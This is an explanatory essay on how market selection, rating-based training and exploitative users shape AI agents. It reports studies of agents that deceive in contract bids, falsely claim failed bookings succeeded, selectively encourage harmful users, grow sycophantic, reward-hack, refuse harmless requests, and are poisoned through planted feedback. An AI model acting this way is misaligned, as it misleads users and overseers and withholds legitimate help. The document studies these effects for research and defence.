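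In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets the same three conditions. Many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders stopped aggressive dogs from reproducing. Natural selection tends to produce selfish animals when nobody controls which ones breed, but people still decide which AI systems to build, release and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich therefore regard today's AI as domesticated.

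They also argue that competition can make a technology safer. Flying became much less dangerous while airlines competed for passengers, because passengers cared about safety and regulators demanded it. But they accept that domesticated animals can be dangerous, since some breeders want fighting dogs, and they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves without human control and competed for resources would be a grave threat.

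The debate in 2026 was largely about how close that threat is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned that AI capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. Their abstract, in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argued that the cutting-edge development methods they describe count as breeding, because people set the benchmarks and decide what to copy.

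In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry note that Boudry shares their concern about uncontrolled evolution and disputes only how close it is. They appeal to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious harm. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), Rana and Singh add that regulators need measurable thresholds to use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems.

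The breeder scenario fits an agent that sells goods or handles refunds, and the outcome depends on what the breeder wants. Hendrycks's conclusion holds only if agents with fewer constraints earn more for their deployers, even after fines, lost customers and bad publicity. The domestication argument is reassuring only if the people choosing agents notice ungenerous or deceptive conduct and want less of it. Airline passengers had a strong reason to want safety, because they would be on the plane if it crashed. But someone misled by a company's negotiating agent usually had no say in choosing that agent, and the company may profit from the deception.

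### A market that charged for every word

Selection can eliminate a trait even when no one intends it to. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues showed this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), using populations of 20 agents. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts.

In each of 25 rounds, every agent in a population answered the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors, had Claude write a variation of its prompt, and gave that to a replacement agent. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and never learned the rules of the market, so they couldn't plan.

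The researchers ran two markets. In one, an agent lost 500 units for each wrong answer, so it had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other, mistakes carried no fine, but an agent paid one unit for each token, the fragments of text that language models produce, so it broke even at 100 tokens. In a neutral group without money, the researchers replaced two random agents each round with rewritten copies of other random agents, to see what rewriting did without selection.

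| Average of ten runs | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Charging for tokens made agents much less accurate, although nothing in that market rewarded mistakes. Pilgrim and colleagues explain this by correlated traits, which change together because they share an underlying cause. A language model is better at long multiplication when it writes out the steps, which takes tokens. One surviving prompt in the token market began "You are a silent calculator". Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82. It was almost as strong in the neutral group, at 0.78, so the model had this property without any selection.

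Accuracy in the neutral group rose by 29 points. This rise was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running 12 tests, but it suggests that Claude tends to make prompts more careful when it rewrites them. Some of the improvement in the market with fines may therefore have come from rewriting rather than from the fines. The token charge worked against this tendency. Accuracy in that market fell by 27 points from its starting level and finished 57 points below the neutral group.

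Deployers might lose generous agents in the same way. A company that keeps the service agents with the shortest conversations could end up with agents that refuse requests quickly, because listening to a customer's case takes time. But if helpfulness and generosity go together, as Anthropic suspected in its shop, a company that selects helpful agents might keep generous ones without intending to. Nobody in this experiment gave or received anything, so it can't show which correlation is stronger.

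The market was also unrealistic because it paid full price for wrong answers. Customers who checked the answers would soon stop paying, although Pilgrim and colleagues point out that in some domains people can't or don't check. The token market is a problem for the domestication argument because people set its rules and still got a trait they had not selected for. They can change the rules if they see the problem, but to see it they first have to measure the trait that is disappearing.

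### Training on what an audience prefers

Companies can also change the model itself by training it on whatever wins customers over. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, this way. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories.

A model wrote two messages about each product, candidate or story, and 20 people simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini chose between them. In one training method, the model learned to imitate the message that most of the simulated people preferred. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict their comments. GPT-4o then checked messages about new products, candidates and stories for harmful content.

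The paper's abstract reports large increases, including 188.6% more disinformation on social media. The table shows the percentage of messages with each problem. Of the two figures after training, the first is for imitation alone and the second is for text feedback.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.4, 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.4, 2.6 |
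| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7 | 7.0, 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4, 6.4 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7 | 30.0, 29.9 | 23.0 | 24.5, 25.0 |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6 | 1.7, 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2, 1.4 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 | 4.0, 4.8 | 7.8 | 6.6, 5.5 |

The 188.6% increase is Qwen's rise in disinformation from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's disinformation in the same task fell by 15% with imitation and 29% with text feedback. Every other problem became more common in both models, but often by less than one percentage point.

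The abstract also combines results from different models and training methods:

- **Sales.** It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are Llama's, but the sales figure comes from imitation, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise comes from text feedback, with a sales gain of 5.9%.
- **Elections.** The 4.9% gain in vote share is Llama's with text feedback. The increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populist rhetoric are Qwen's with imitation, which gained only 2.4%.
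- **Social media.** All the figures come from Qwen with text feedback, so this pairing is sound.

These gains measure how often a simulated audience preferred the trained model's pitch to the untrained model's, not sales or votes in the usual sense. A 6.3% increase in sales means that the audience chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time, when 50% would be a tie.

Lying seems to have contributed little to the models' success in sales, although El and Zou describe the results as trading honesty and safety for competitive success. Text feedback raised Llama's rate of misrepresentation by about 0.3 percentage points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a sure loss into a win, this would explain only about 0.3 points of Llama's 5.9-point gain in sales. Qwen became more misleading, but its sales hardly improved. On social media, disinformation could explain more of Qwen's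 7.5-point advantage, because it rose by 3.1 points.

Human judges also preferred the pitches from Llama trained with text feedback, choosing them over the untrained model's pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. Very few of the trained model's pitches contained misrepresentations, so this mainly shows that it had learned to write more appealing pitches.

It's also unclear how much of the dishonesty was a response to the audience. One trained model changed a bombing's reported death toll from at least 78 to 80, which could have been an error. El and Zou mainly compare the trained models with the untrained ones, so fine-tuning itself may have made some errors more common. Training another copy on messages picked at random would help separate the effect of the audience from that of fine-tuning, as the neutral group did in the arithmetic market.

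### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

An agent can also adapt by studying its own failures. In *Evolving Deception*, pairs of AI agents bid against each other for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile of its abilities, costs and limitations. As the client, GPT-4o chose the winner based only on what the bidders said. Afterwards, an agent could review the exchange and rewrite its own instructions.

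The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the instructions neither allowed nor prohibited deception, the agents made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions before any rewriting and 90% to 98% afterwards. They won at most 10% of contracts before rewriting and 20% to 48% afterwards.

Deception was therefore nearly universal before the agents adapted, but it became more thorough afterwards. For GPT-5, the paper's measure of how much of the conversation was deceptive rose from 64% to 78%. The deception was probably not a mistake, because agents that had freely rewritten their instructions recognised all of their own deception when the researchers asked them to assess it.

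The paper also calls deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once nearly everyone uses it, a few newcomers with a different strategy can't do better. To test this, researchers would have to put a few honest bidders into a population of deceptive ones and see whether the honest ones spread over many generations. The agents in this experiment rewrote their instructions only once. The researchers chose this to isolate the immediate effect of a single rewrite, but one rewrite can't show that deception is stable. The clients also had no chance to discover that a winning bidder couldn't do the work, so deceptive bidders faced no later penalty.

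Some agents received guidance to favour honest strategies when they rewrote their instructions, and Gemini won every contract this way. But the paper concludes that honesty transfers less well to new situations. The evidence from Qwen, another model, is a win rate of 67% in nine new scenarios with honesty guidance and 100% with guidance to deceive, a difference of three contracts.

About 40% of the supposedly honest agents' conversation was still deceptive. Those running on the models Gemini and Kimi made more than five deceptive claims per session, compared with fewer than four for agents that rewrote their instructions freely. The paper interprets the higher number as extra rhetorical effort to compensate for honesty, but it defines the measure as a count of deceptive claims. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well an honest bidder would do.

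### Generosity over ten generations

In an older experiment, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied generosity itself. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, language models repeatedly played a donor game, in which one player can give something up to benefit another. After each of ten generations, the more successful half of the agents survived. New agents received advice from the survivors and wrote their own strategies.

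Cooperation and payoffs rose over the generations among agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Cooperation fell among those using GPT-4o, and those using Gemini 1.5 showed no reliable improvement. The same selection rule had opposite effects on different models, perhaps because the outcome depended on how cooperative the agents were at the start, as in the earlier worked example.

However, Vallinder and Hughes couldn't rule out that the changes came from how each model writes new strategies rather than from which agents survived. The rise in accuracy in the neutral arithmetic group suggests that this kind of bias can be large. The three models are also several generations old, so the results are a poor guide to current models' behavior.

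### Where exploiters would make a difference

None of these experiments included customers who took advantage of generous agents. The agents competed for approval, contracts or survival, and these pressures may not affect them in the same way as losses to exploiters. A shopper choosing between two sellers would probably prefer the one whose agent concedes more, so competition for customers could favour generosity.

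The effect of exploitation also depends on how companies select their agents. Suppose a service agent earns $10 from each honest customer and loses $40 to each exploiter, and that 5% of customers are exploiters. A generous agent that serves everyone earns $7.50 per customer on average. A guarded agent that refuses all exploiters but also drives away a tenth of honest customers earns $8.55.

If companies drop only agents that lose money, both the generous agent and the guarded one survive. The generous agent would lose money only if more than 20% of customers were exploiters. But if companies copy whichever agent earns the most, the guarded one spreads even though the generous one is profitable. The guarded agent would lose this advantage if it drove away more than about 21% of honest customers.

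Researchers could adapt the arithmetic market to compare agents that meet exploiters with agents that don't, as suggested earlier for trained negotiators. One population would handle both honest and false refund requests, and lose money on each false claim it paid. The other would receive only honest requests. Researchers would then check whether only the first population became ruder or less truthful towards honest customers.

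## Which way does feedback from users push?

Who judges an agent during training affects whether it is pushed to be more or less generous. A shop can train its service agent on the shop's own measure of success, such as profit, or on customer ratings. When customers exploit the agent, these two measures can push it in opposite directions.

Training on human ratings usually has two steps. First, paid raters or the agent's own users compare pairs of responses, or give single responses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the developer trains a second model to predict their judgements. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the agent to produce responses that the second model scores highly.

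### A refund that nobody can check

Suppose customers ask for $40 refunds and the shop can't verify their claims. An honest customer who gets the money stays and brings in another $60 of profit, but leaves if the agent refuses. A fraudster takes the money and brings in nothing. If a share f of requests is fraudulent, granting a request earns the shop, on average,

60(1 − f) − 40

dollars more than refusing it. Granting therefore pays only while f is below one third.

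| Fraudulent requests | Average gain from granting | Profit favours | Ratings favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $14 | Granting | Granting |
| 30% | $2 | Granting | Granting |
| 40% | −$4 | Refusing | Granting |
| 60% | −$16 | Refusing | Granting |

The last column is the same in every row because everyone who asks for a refund would rather get it. A fraudster's thumbs-up counts as much as an honest customer's, so a fraudster who gets $40 also helps train the agent to grant the next request. Other customers may pay for the fraud through higher prices, but they don't rate these conversations.

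*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when training on ratings makes a model more sycophantic, which it defines as endorsing a user's false belief. Agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher for the model's agreeable answers than for its corrective ones, where r is the reward for an answer and β is the strength of the training.

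In the refund case, suppose every grant earns a reward of 1 and every refusal earns 0. Training then multiplies the odds of a grant by e^β. With β = 1, an agent that granted half of all requests before training would grant 73% afterward, and one that granted 1% would grant 2.7%. Ratings therefore affect an undecided agent most. Because the formula is exponential, a few agreeable answers with very high rewards can also outweigh many mediocre ones, so strong training can increase agreement even if raters prefer corrections on average.

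### The GPT-4o update

In the best-known real case, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users who tried the model before release seemed to like it, while some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users, and later called this the wrong decision.

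This case doesn't isolate the effect of ratings, because OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and recent data and published no estimate of how much each change contributed. The case does show that a developer can overrule its users' ratings once it notices the result. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* promised changes to training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

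### Do raters prefer agreement?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reported that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of a set of Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single sycophantic response or conversation made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. Yet they trusted the sycophantic models more and were more willing to use them again. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy.

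Ratings collected for training show a weaker preference. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets of human judgements. For each, they took the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response and subtracted the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Who judged | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
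|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement was harmless, because the user was right. The last column covers cases where agreement was clearly inappropriate, which the website's users still strongly favoured and the annotators slightly disfavoured. The datasets also contain different questions and responses, so the difference may not be entirely due to who did the rating. But the pattern suggests that a shop might get different results if someone other than the customer rated a refund conversation.

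Replacing the raters with an AI judge may not solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against AI judges and found about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement when the grading criteria emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness than when the criteria suppressed those values. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to have this effect.

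People may also blame ratings too much for sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Training on preferences increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the models had learned from ordinary text and example conversations.

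One of those measures counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that such measures confuse the influence of the user's claim with how firmly the model held its original answer. That criticism doesn't apply to the other two measures, which gave similar results. However, Yang and colleagues studied models trained on fixed sets of ranked responses, so their findings are weaker evidence about what happens when a company keeps retraining its agent on its own customers' reactions.

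All this evidence concerns agreement, which costs a developer nothing. None of these studies measured whether ratings make agents give away money, such as a $40 refund. Anthropic suspected that helpfulness training made its shopkeeping agent too generous, which is closer to the refund case, but it didn't test this.

### Learning which users to mislead

An agent trained on ratings can also learn to seem helpful without being helpful. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

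In one task, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to rate the model badly when it admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, even though, unlike the profit-trained negotiators, it had no money to gain by lying.

In another task, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful things they wanted to do. Most gave it high ratings for sound advice, but some gave it high ratings for encouraging them. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the change.

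Williams and colleagues found similar problems in larger models, but they used only simulated users, which they designed to reward bad conduct. The experiments therefore show what training on such ratings can do, but not how common such ratings are. They also show why a high rating isn't evidence of benevolence. It records how the user felt at the time, and a user may be satisfied because they wrongly believe a booking was made.

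### Users who feed an agent bad data

People can exploit the way an agent learns as well as its willingness to pay. Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot released on Twitter in 2016, soon posted racist messages and denied the Holocaust. A BBC report in the AI Incident Database says Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users and took Tay offline within 24 hours.

Microsoft didn't explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reported a common belief that people asked Tay to repeat phrases, which it then learned. Tay is a rare public example of a company withdrawing an agent because people took advantage of it. Microsoft said it would bring Tay back only when it was confident it could do better.

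Votes can have a similar effect. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone with only ordinary user access could plant false claims in a model that learns from feedback. After training on 100 malicious examples among 10,000 normal ones, a small model chose false financial news in 73% of two-choice questions, compared with 34% without the malicious examples.

The attack's effect depended mainly on the number of malicious examples, not their share. Honest feedback did little to cancel out planted claims, whereas a shop can tolerate fraud in up to a third of refund requests because honest customers make up for the loss. The attack was much weaker when the model answered freely. Even with 5,000 malicious examples out of 10,000, the model gave the planted answer only 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues couldn't test the safeguards that commercial systems may have.

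### Filtering out the trolls

A developer can protect its data by learning only from users it trusts. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a program that learned to recognise unsafe messages from users' labels. The program's error rate was 4% with honest users and 31% when half the users were trolls who mislabelled most of their messages.

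The best filter cut this to 12%. It compared each user's labels with the program's own predictions, rejected everything from users who disagreed too often, and removed suspicious labels from the rest. But when every user was honest, the same filter raised the error rate from 4% to 5%, because it threw away good data. It also raised the rate from 21% to 28% when trolls submitted only subtly unsafe messages and marked them safe.

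Bad input is common enough to give developers a reason to filter it. In a sample of conversations with BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot from Meta, paid reviewers judged 31% of people's messages to be poor quality, and 42% of those poor-quality messages to be rude or inappropriate.

Filtering makes the developer more guarded, because users must earn the right to influence the agent through their feedback. It doesn't have to change how the agent treats them, since the agent can still give a refund to a customer whose votes no longer count. The agent would become more guarded if the company also showed it the trust scores, or if the filter removed so much feedback from honest but unusual customers that the agent never learned to serve them. Whether suspicion learned from one group spreads to others is a separate question.

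Filtering out every fraudster's vote also wouldn't reverse the pressure in the refund example, because honest customers want refunds too and their votes would still favour granting them.

### When profit and ratings both count

A shop could train its agent on profit and ratings together. Suppose the training treats a good rating as worth v dollars more than a bad one. Granting then scores higher than refusing while

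f < (20 + v) / 60.

If v is $10, the agent keeps granting requests until half of them are fraudulent, instead of a third. If v is $40 or more, it never refuses. A small change in the weight of the ratings can therefore change the agent's policy completely, which may be what happened when OpenAI added its new signal.

Shapira and colleagues suggest penalizing agreement just enough to stop training from increasing it. In the earlier example, where a grant earned 1 and a refusal 0, a penalty of 1 would leave the agent granting refunds as often as it did before training. The shop still wouldn't know whether that original rate was right.

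Combining the signals can also reward the agent for saying that a refund is on its way and never sending it. If customers rate the conversation immediately, the false promise earns the good rating and saves the $40. Suppose an honest customer who never receives the money leaves, just as after a refusal. The false promise then always scores higher than an open refusal, and it scores higher than a real refund once more than a third of requests are fraudulent. Above that fraud rate, adding ratings makes the agent dishonest and no more generous.

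The shop could try to remove false promises from the training data. Williams and colleagues tried something similar with their booking agent, using another AI model to discard harmful conversations before training. The agent stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk people out of making them. A refund agent trained this way might learn to talk customers out of their claims.

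## Does guarding against exploiters teach an agent to distrust everyone?

A shop that loses money to refund fraud might train its service agent to turn fraudsters away. The hypothesis is that training an agent to resist a narrow class of exploitative users also lowers its trust or goodwill towards honest users, or in unrelated tasks. If so, a few exploiters could make an agent less generous to everyone.

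We found no published experiment that tests this directly. Researchers could compare an agent trained on both honest and false refund requests with a copy trained only on honest ones, as suggested earlier. They would then test both with honest customers and on unrelated tasks, such as giving advice.

Researchers would need to measure trust and goodwill separately, because an agent can doubt a customer's story and still wish the customer well. They could measure trust by how often the agent believes true statements, and goodwill by how much it gives when it can get nothing back.

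An agent can refuse some honest customers without being too suspicious. If 40% of the claims in training were false and the agent can't tell which, it has good reason to doubt everyone. A fairer test would give it some evidence. Suppose 90% of honest customers can send a photo of the damaged item, and 10% of fraudsters can fake one. Even an agent that expects 40% of claims to be false should then conclude that a customer with a photo is about 93% likely to be honest. If it still refuses, it is more distrustful than its training justified.

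### Models that read about exploiters

The closest experiment is in *Social Priors* by Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026). They fine-tuned (further trained) copies of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, on invented articles, reports and forum threads about how people use AI chatbots. Each copy was trained on over 12,000 documents about the same tasks, and only the users' main motive differed between sets. Most users wanted to help others in one set and to exploit others in another.

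The models given text about exploiters attributed bad intent to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. When a request could serve either good or bad ends, the models given this text attributed bad intent 99% of the time, regardless of the user's earlier requests.

The models also played a trust game. Each had $10 and chose how much to send to another player, who received three times that amount and could return some of it. The table shows the average amount sent when the model could see ten of the other player's past exchanges.

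| Other player | Model that read about exploiters | Model that read about helpers |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot user with a good record | $3.70 | $8.60 |
| Person with a good record | $7.30 | $8.60 |
| Person with a bad record | $0.08 | $4.30 |
| Random device with a bad record | $7.19 | $5.40 |

The models distrusted chatbot users most, the group in the documents, but they also distrusted people in general. A general reluctance to risk money doesn't explain this, because the same models sent $7.19 to a device that had repaid as little as the person who got eight cents. The result for chatbot users matters most for the hypothesis, because they had repaid generously ten times and still received less than half as much as they did from the other model.

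These models helped with malicious requests more often than the original model did. In a simulated fishery, Kumar and colleagues placed one of them among four ordinary agents that could otherwise share a lake sustainably for a year. The fish stock collapsed early in all 15 runs, and each time the added model had privately planned to mislead the others. Reading about exploiters therefore made the models more suspicious of exploitation and also more willing to exploit others, which self-protection can't explain.

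However, nobody trained these models to resist an exploiter, and the users in the documents exploited other people, not the AI. The effect on trust also depends on which models are compared. With no record to go on, even the models that had read about exploiters sent more money than the original Qwen. When the researchers repeated the experiment with another model, OLMo, reading about exploiters lowered the amount sent to a stranger from $2.30 to $1.10.

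The experiment also suggests that models could learn to distrust users even if no one deliberately trains them to guard against exploiters. When documents about exploiters made up just 1% of the training text, models endorsed the claim that most users are exploitative 64% of the time, compared with 13% after ordinary web text alone. News stories and company reports about people who abuse AI agents may end up in the training data of later models.

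### Cues or character

There are two main explanations for how narrow training could change an agent's behaviour elsewhere. One is that the agent learns a rule based on specific cues. If most of the fraudsters in its training claimed that a parcel never arrived, it may refuse anyone who makes the same claim.

The agent may also learn what kind of agent it is. Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that language models learn to simulate many characters from their training text, and that later training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, an agent that keeps refusing customers may come to act like a character who refuses people.

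The explanations make different predictions for a refund agent:

| | If it learns cues | If it learns a character |
|---|---|---|
| Honest customer who sounds like a fraudster | Meets suspicion | Meets suspicion |
| Honest customer who doesn't | Notices no change | Meets suspicion |
| Unrelated tasks | Stay the same | Show less trust or goodwill |
| Giving a good reason for each refusal in training | Makes little difference | Could stop the spread |
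| Most promising remedy | Honest examples with the same cues | A different motive for the same conduct |

An agent could also learn both, and behave like a suspicious character only when certain cues appear.

### Insecure code and bad character

The best-known evidence for the character explanation is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad conduct leads to bad conduct in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and tests its limits.

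In the original experiment, researchers fine-tuned models to write code with security holes that users hadn't asked for and weren't warned about. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

In a control experiment, users asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on this data did not become broadly misaligned, so the difference must lie in the requests. Betley and colleagues suggested that when the request is benign, malice isn't needed to explain the insecure code.

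A refund agent might respond to its training in a similar way. If it learns to refuse a $40 claim for no visible reason, the refusal fits a stingy or hostile character, but the same refusal fits a fair one if the customer's record shows three false claims. This is an analogy, though, and refusing a fraudster is much less sinister than sabotaging a user's code.

Innocuous training data can also have this effect. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model to express unusual tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos, and the model also became somewhat misaligned. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect.

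*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that training a model on bad data in a narrow domain activates internal features linked to misaligned personas, and that fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data can reverse the misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues strengthened individual features of this kind in well-behaved models, which raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62%. When they searched a million web documents for the source of these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

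But cues still matter a great deal. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the instructions asked for the answer as Python code, the rate rose to 25%. With the same instructions, a model trained on only 20% insecure code still gave misaligned answers 22% of the time.

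The control with a benign purpose had a similar weakness. GPT-4.1 trained on that data behaved well on ordinary questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question was framed as being for class materials. For GPT-4o, the rate was 0.3%.

Dubiński and colleagues think models can learn "conditional personas", which appear only in certain contexts. A refund agent could therefore pass every test on ordinary conversation and still treat an honest customer as a fraudster once the word "refund" comes up. To detect this, a deployer would have to test the agent with honest requests that closely resemble the fraudulent ones in its training.

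### Changing what the agent infers

If an agent's character depends on the apparent reason for its conduct, a developer might be able to limit the spread by supplying a different reason. Inoculation prompting does this by adding an instruction during training that gives a reason for the unwanted conduct, then removing the instruction before use.

Tan and colleagues illustrated this with a model trained on answers written entirely in Spanish and capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. It had learned only the habit that the instruction didn't mention.

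Tan and colleagues then applied the method to insecure code by telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant. When they removed that instruction after training, the model still wrote insecure code but showed much less misconduct elsewhere. An instruction that mentioned coding but not the faults in the code didn't help. They think an accurate instruction makes the bad examples less surprising, so the model as a whole needs to change less during training.

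Anthropic has used inoculation in more realistic training. In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the company studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating a test instead of doing the task. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the cheating led to broader misalignment, and inoculation substantially reduced that misalignment. To inoculate a model in this setting, trainers can simply tell it that cheating is allowed on these coding tasks.

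The refund agent might be told that every customer in a certain set of examples has a record of fraud. It could then learn to refuse those customers without concluding that customers in general are dishonest or that it is itself hostile.

The instruction used for inoculation can later trigger the behavior that inoculation was meant to prevent. Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation on data that leads a model to take on the character of Hitler. Without special instructions, the inoculated models rarely or never claimed to be him. When given the training instruction again, they did so nearly 100% of the time. Some also did so when given the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters. By analogy, telling an inoculated refund agent not to treat customers as fraudsters might make it suspicious of them again.

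The problem was smaller when models trained on their own answers, as they usually do in reinforcement learning. In an experiment on lying about trivia, repeating the training instruction led GPT-4.1 to give misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own answers, and 21.6% of the time if it had trained on another model's.

### Refusing harmless requests

Developers already train models to resist one class of users, those who ask for help with something harmful. This often makes models refuse harmless requests too. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of failure in 21 open models, most of them small and none of them recent frontier models. These are four of their results on a benchmark of requests that look risky:

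| Model | Harmless requests it refused | Harmful requests it helped with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). Qwen resisted harmful requests at least as well as Llama while refusing far fewer harmless ones. So an agent can be hard to exploit without distrusting everyone, and general distrust doesn't guarantee protection.

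Many of these refusals seem to be responses to cues in the prompt. When a user wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish, Llama-3-8B declined to reply, saying its response might seem discriminatory. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes such cases to models learning to associate refusal with harmless wording that appears in harmful training examples. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), which separates stock refusal phrases in the training answers from the reasons given for refusing, found that these phrases are also a significant cause.

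Training aimed at character may do less damage. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) tested a method that teaches a model to reject undesirable descriptions of itself. The resulting model answered most of 1,000 harmless prompts that look toxic. A model defended with another method, LAT, resisted attacks about equally well but refused 99% of the harmless prompts.

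### Over-defence against hidden instructions

Training against prompt injection is closer to the refund case, because it is meant to stop people from manipulating an agent at its owner's expense. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email that tells it to send money. Over-defence occurs when a model trained to resist these attacks also rejects harmless text.

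Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, gave models trained to resist prompt attacks two harmless exam questions in one message. With a defence called StruQ, Llama 3 refused 6% of the questions that came first and 90% of those that came second. Without the defence, it refused at most 4% in either position. Attacks in the training data usually came late in the text, so the model seems to have learned to reject whatever came late. A generally distrustful model would have refused the first question more often as well.

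Training an agent to resist attacks can make it refuse tasks before it has read anything suspicious. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, tested defended models on 97 tasks that required tools, such as reading a calendar or making a payment. Llama 3 defended by SecAlign, another training method, refused to take the first step in 47% of the tasks, compared with 1% for the undefended model. At that point, the defended model had seen only its instructions and the user's request.

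The defended models in the same study also refused 25% to 71% of 61 harmless technical texts containing phrases such as "override timeout settings". The undefended models refused none. The defences even lowered Llama's refusal rate for real attacks, from 83% to 37% with StruQ and to 27% with SecAlign.

The paper's abstract exaggerates one of the effects by comparing figures from different base models. It says defended models run out of steps on 99% of tasks, compared with 13% for undefended models, but SecAlign raised the rate from 49.5% to 99% for Mistral and from 13.4% to 36.1% for Llama.

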